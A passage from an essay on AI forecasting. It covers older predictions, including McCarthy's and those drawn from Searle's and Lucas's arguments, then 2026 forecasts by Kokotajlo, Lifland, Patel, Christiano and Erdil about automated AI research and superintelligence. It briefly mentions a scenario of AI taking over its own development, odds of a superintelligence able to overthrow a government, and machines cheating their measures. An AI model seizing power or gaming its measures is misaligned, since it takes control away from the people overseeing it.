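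McCarthy therefore had a good reason for not giving a date. But he also claimed that much faster computers and bigger neural networks wouldn't be enough, and he seems to have been at least partly wrong about that. Researchers did need new ideas, such as better network designs, but much of the progress since then has come from more computation and more text. A range of 5 to 500 years also deserves little credit for being right, because human-level AI, if it is possible at all, would probably arrive within that range.

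### Arguments that predict very little

Searle's Chinese room doesn't predict that machines will fail at any task, but Armstrong and colleagues extracted three predictions from the intuitions behind it:

- Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning may help people to design better AI.
- Researchers who credit simple symbol-handling programs with understanding will not succeed with that approach.
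- A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that only copies what the mind does.

They judged in 2014 that the first two predictions had come true, because researchers had largely moved away from the kind of program Searle criticised. That shift supports the prediction about symbol-handling programs but hardly supports the one about philosophy, since the methods that replaced those programs owed little to new theories of meaning.

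They thought it was too early to judge the prediction about brain-like components. The prediction concerns two equally good teams trying to pass Turing's test, one by programming ordinary computers and the other by building something like a brain. If only brain-like parts produce understanding, and faking understanding is harder than having it, the second team should win. So far the programmers are well ahead, since GPT-4.5 has won five-minute imitation games on ordinary digital hardware. Its network is loosely based on the brain, but it is still a program, so Searle's argument applies to it. But the contest hasn't been fair, because hardly anyone has tried to build something like a brain.

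Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem also puts no limit on what machines can do in practice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a weaker prediction that fits the intuition behind the argument, that advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference, which hasn't been a major obstacle for language models. They also find that Lucas tacitly assumes a real program resembles an ideal reasoner that instantly proves everything its axioms imply, whereas real programs, like people, prove only some of it.

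Lucas and Searle could both be right about the nature of minds even if every one of these predictions failed. For that reason, their arguments are of little help in predicting what machines will be able to do in ten years.

### The forecasts of late 2026

Some recent forecasters have done much better than the people in the 2014 study. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote a story about how AI would develop up to 2026. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical forecasts mostly held up. Kokotajlo expected chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, followed by agents that carry out tasks. His political and cultural forecasts mostly failed, including one that the internet would split into separate ideological networks. Nardo attributes the technical successes largely to extending straight lines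 on graphs, a method that doesn't work for politics.

In 2025 Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, with more data, they thought the figure was closer to 75%.

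Even a forecast based on a trend depends heavily on judgement. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months. If it is now *H*, and full automation of programming requires a length of *H**, this will take

$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H}$$

months, leaving out any speed-up from AI doing the research. With *H* at one hour, *d* at 5.5 months and *H** at three working years, or 6,000 hours, the answer is nearly six years. If *d* is 4 months and one working year is enough, it is under four. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo made both of these changes. New measurements supported the faster doubling, but he lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Partly as a result, his median date for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

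The group revised its dates again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. They say AI has reached this level, roughly, when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

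Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month. He had once told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Two years earlier he had asked Dario Amodei why language models, which had read so much, didn't connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries. They now do this in mathematics. Patel thinks the same will happen in AI research, because people can measure whether a new training method works.

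Other forecasters give longer odds or later dates. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The title of an earlier interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, suggests that he used to expect a longer wait.

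Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what will happen once AI does the research. Kokotajlo expects that better AI will probably find much better ways to use the available computers, which will produce still better AI. Erdil doubts that this would continue long enough to bring, say, ten years of progress in six months. That would be twenty times the normal speed, while METR estimated about twice the normal speed for Anthropic, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Erdil would have good reason to change his mind if the speed kept rising without a matching increase in computing power, as would Kokotajlo and Patel if it stayed near twice the normal speed while AI took over more of the research.

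Like Simon, Patel infers general progress from rapid progress in a few areas. His argument is stronger because a single training method now produces machines that can program, prove theorems and write, whereas Simon's examples were separate programs. But the inference could still fail. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't edit his videos. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel discusses Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a machine can't cheat. He suggests several measures of general ability, including how quickly a machine masters a video game it has never seen, and whether a machine trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

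Erdil has made predictions that will be easier to check. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any game on Steam, the online games store, and to control robots that fold laundry about as fast as a person.
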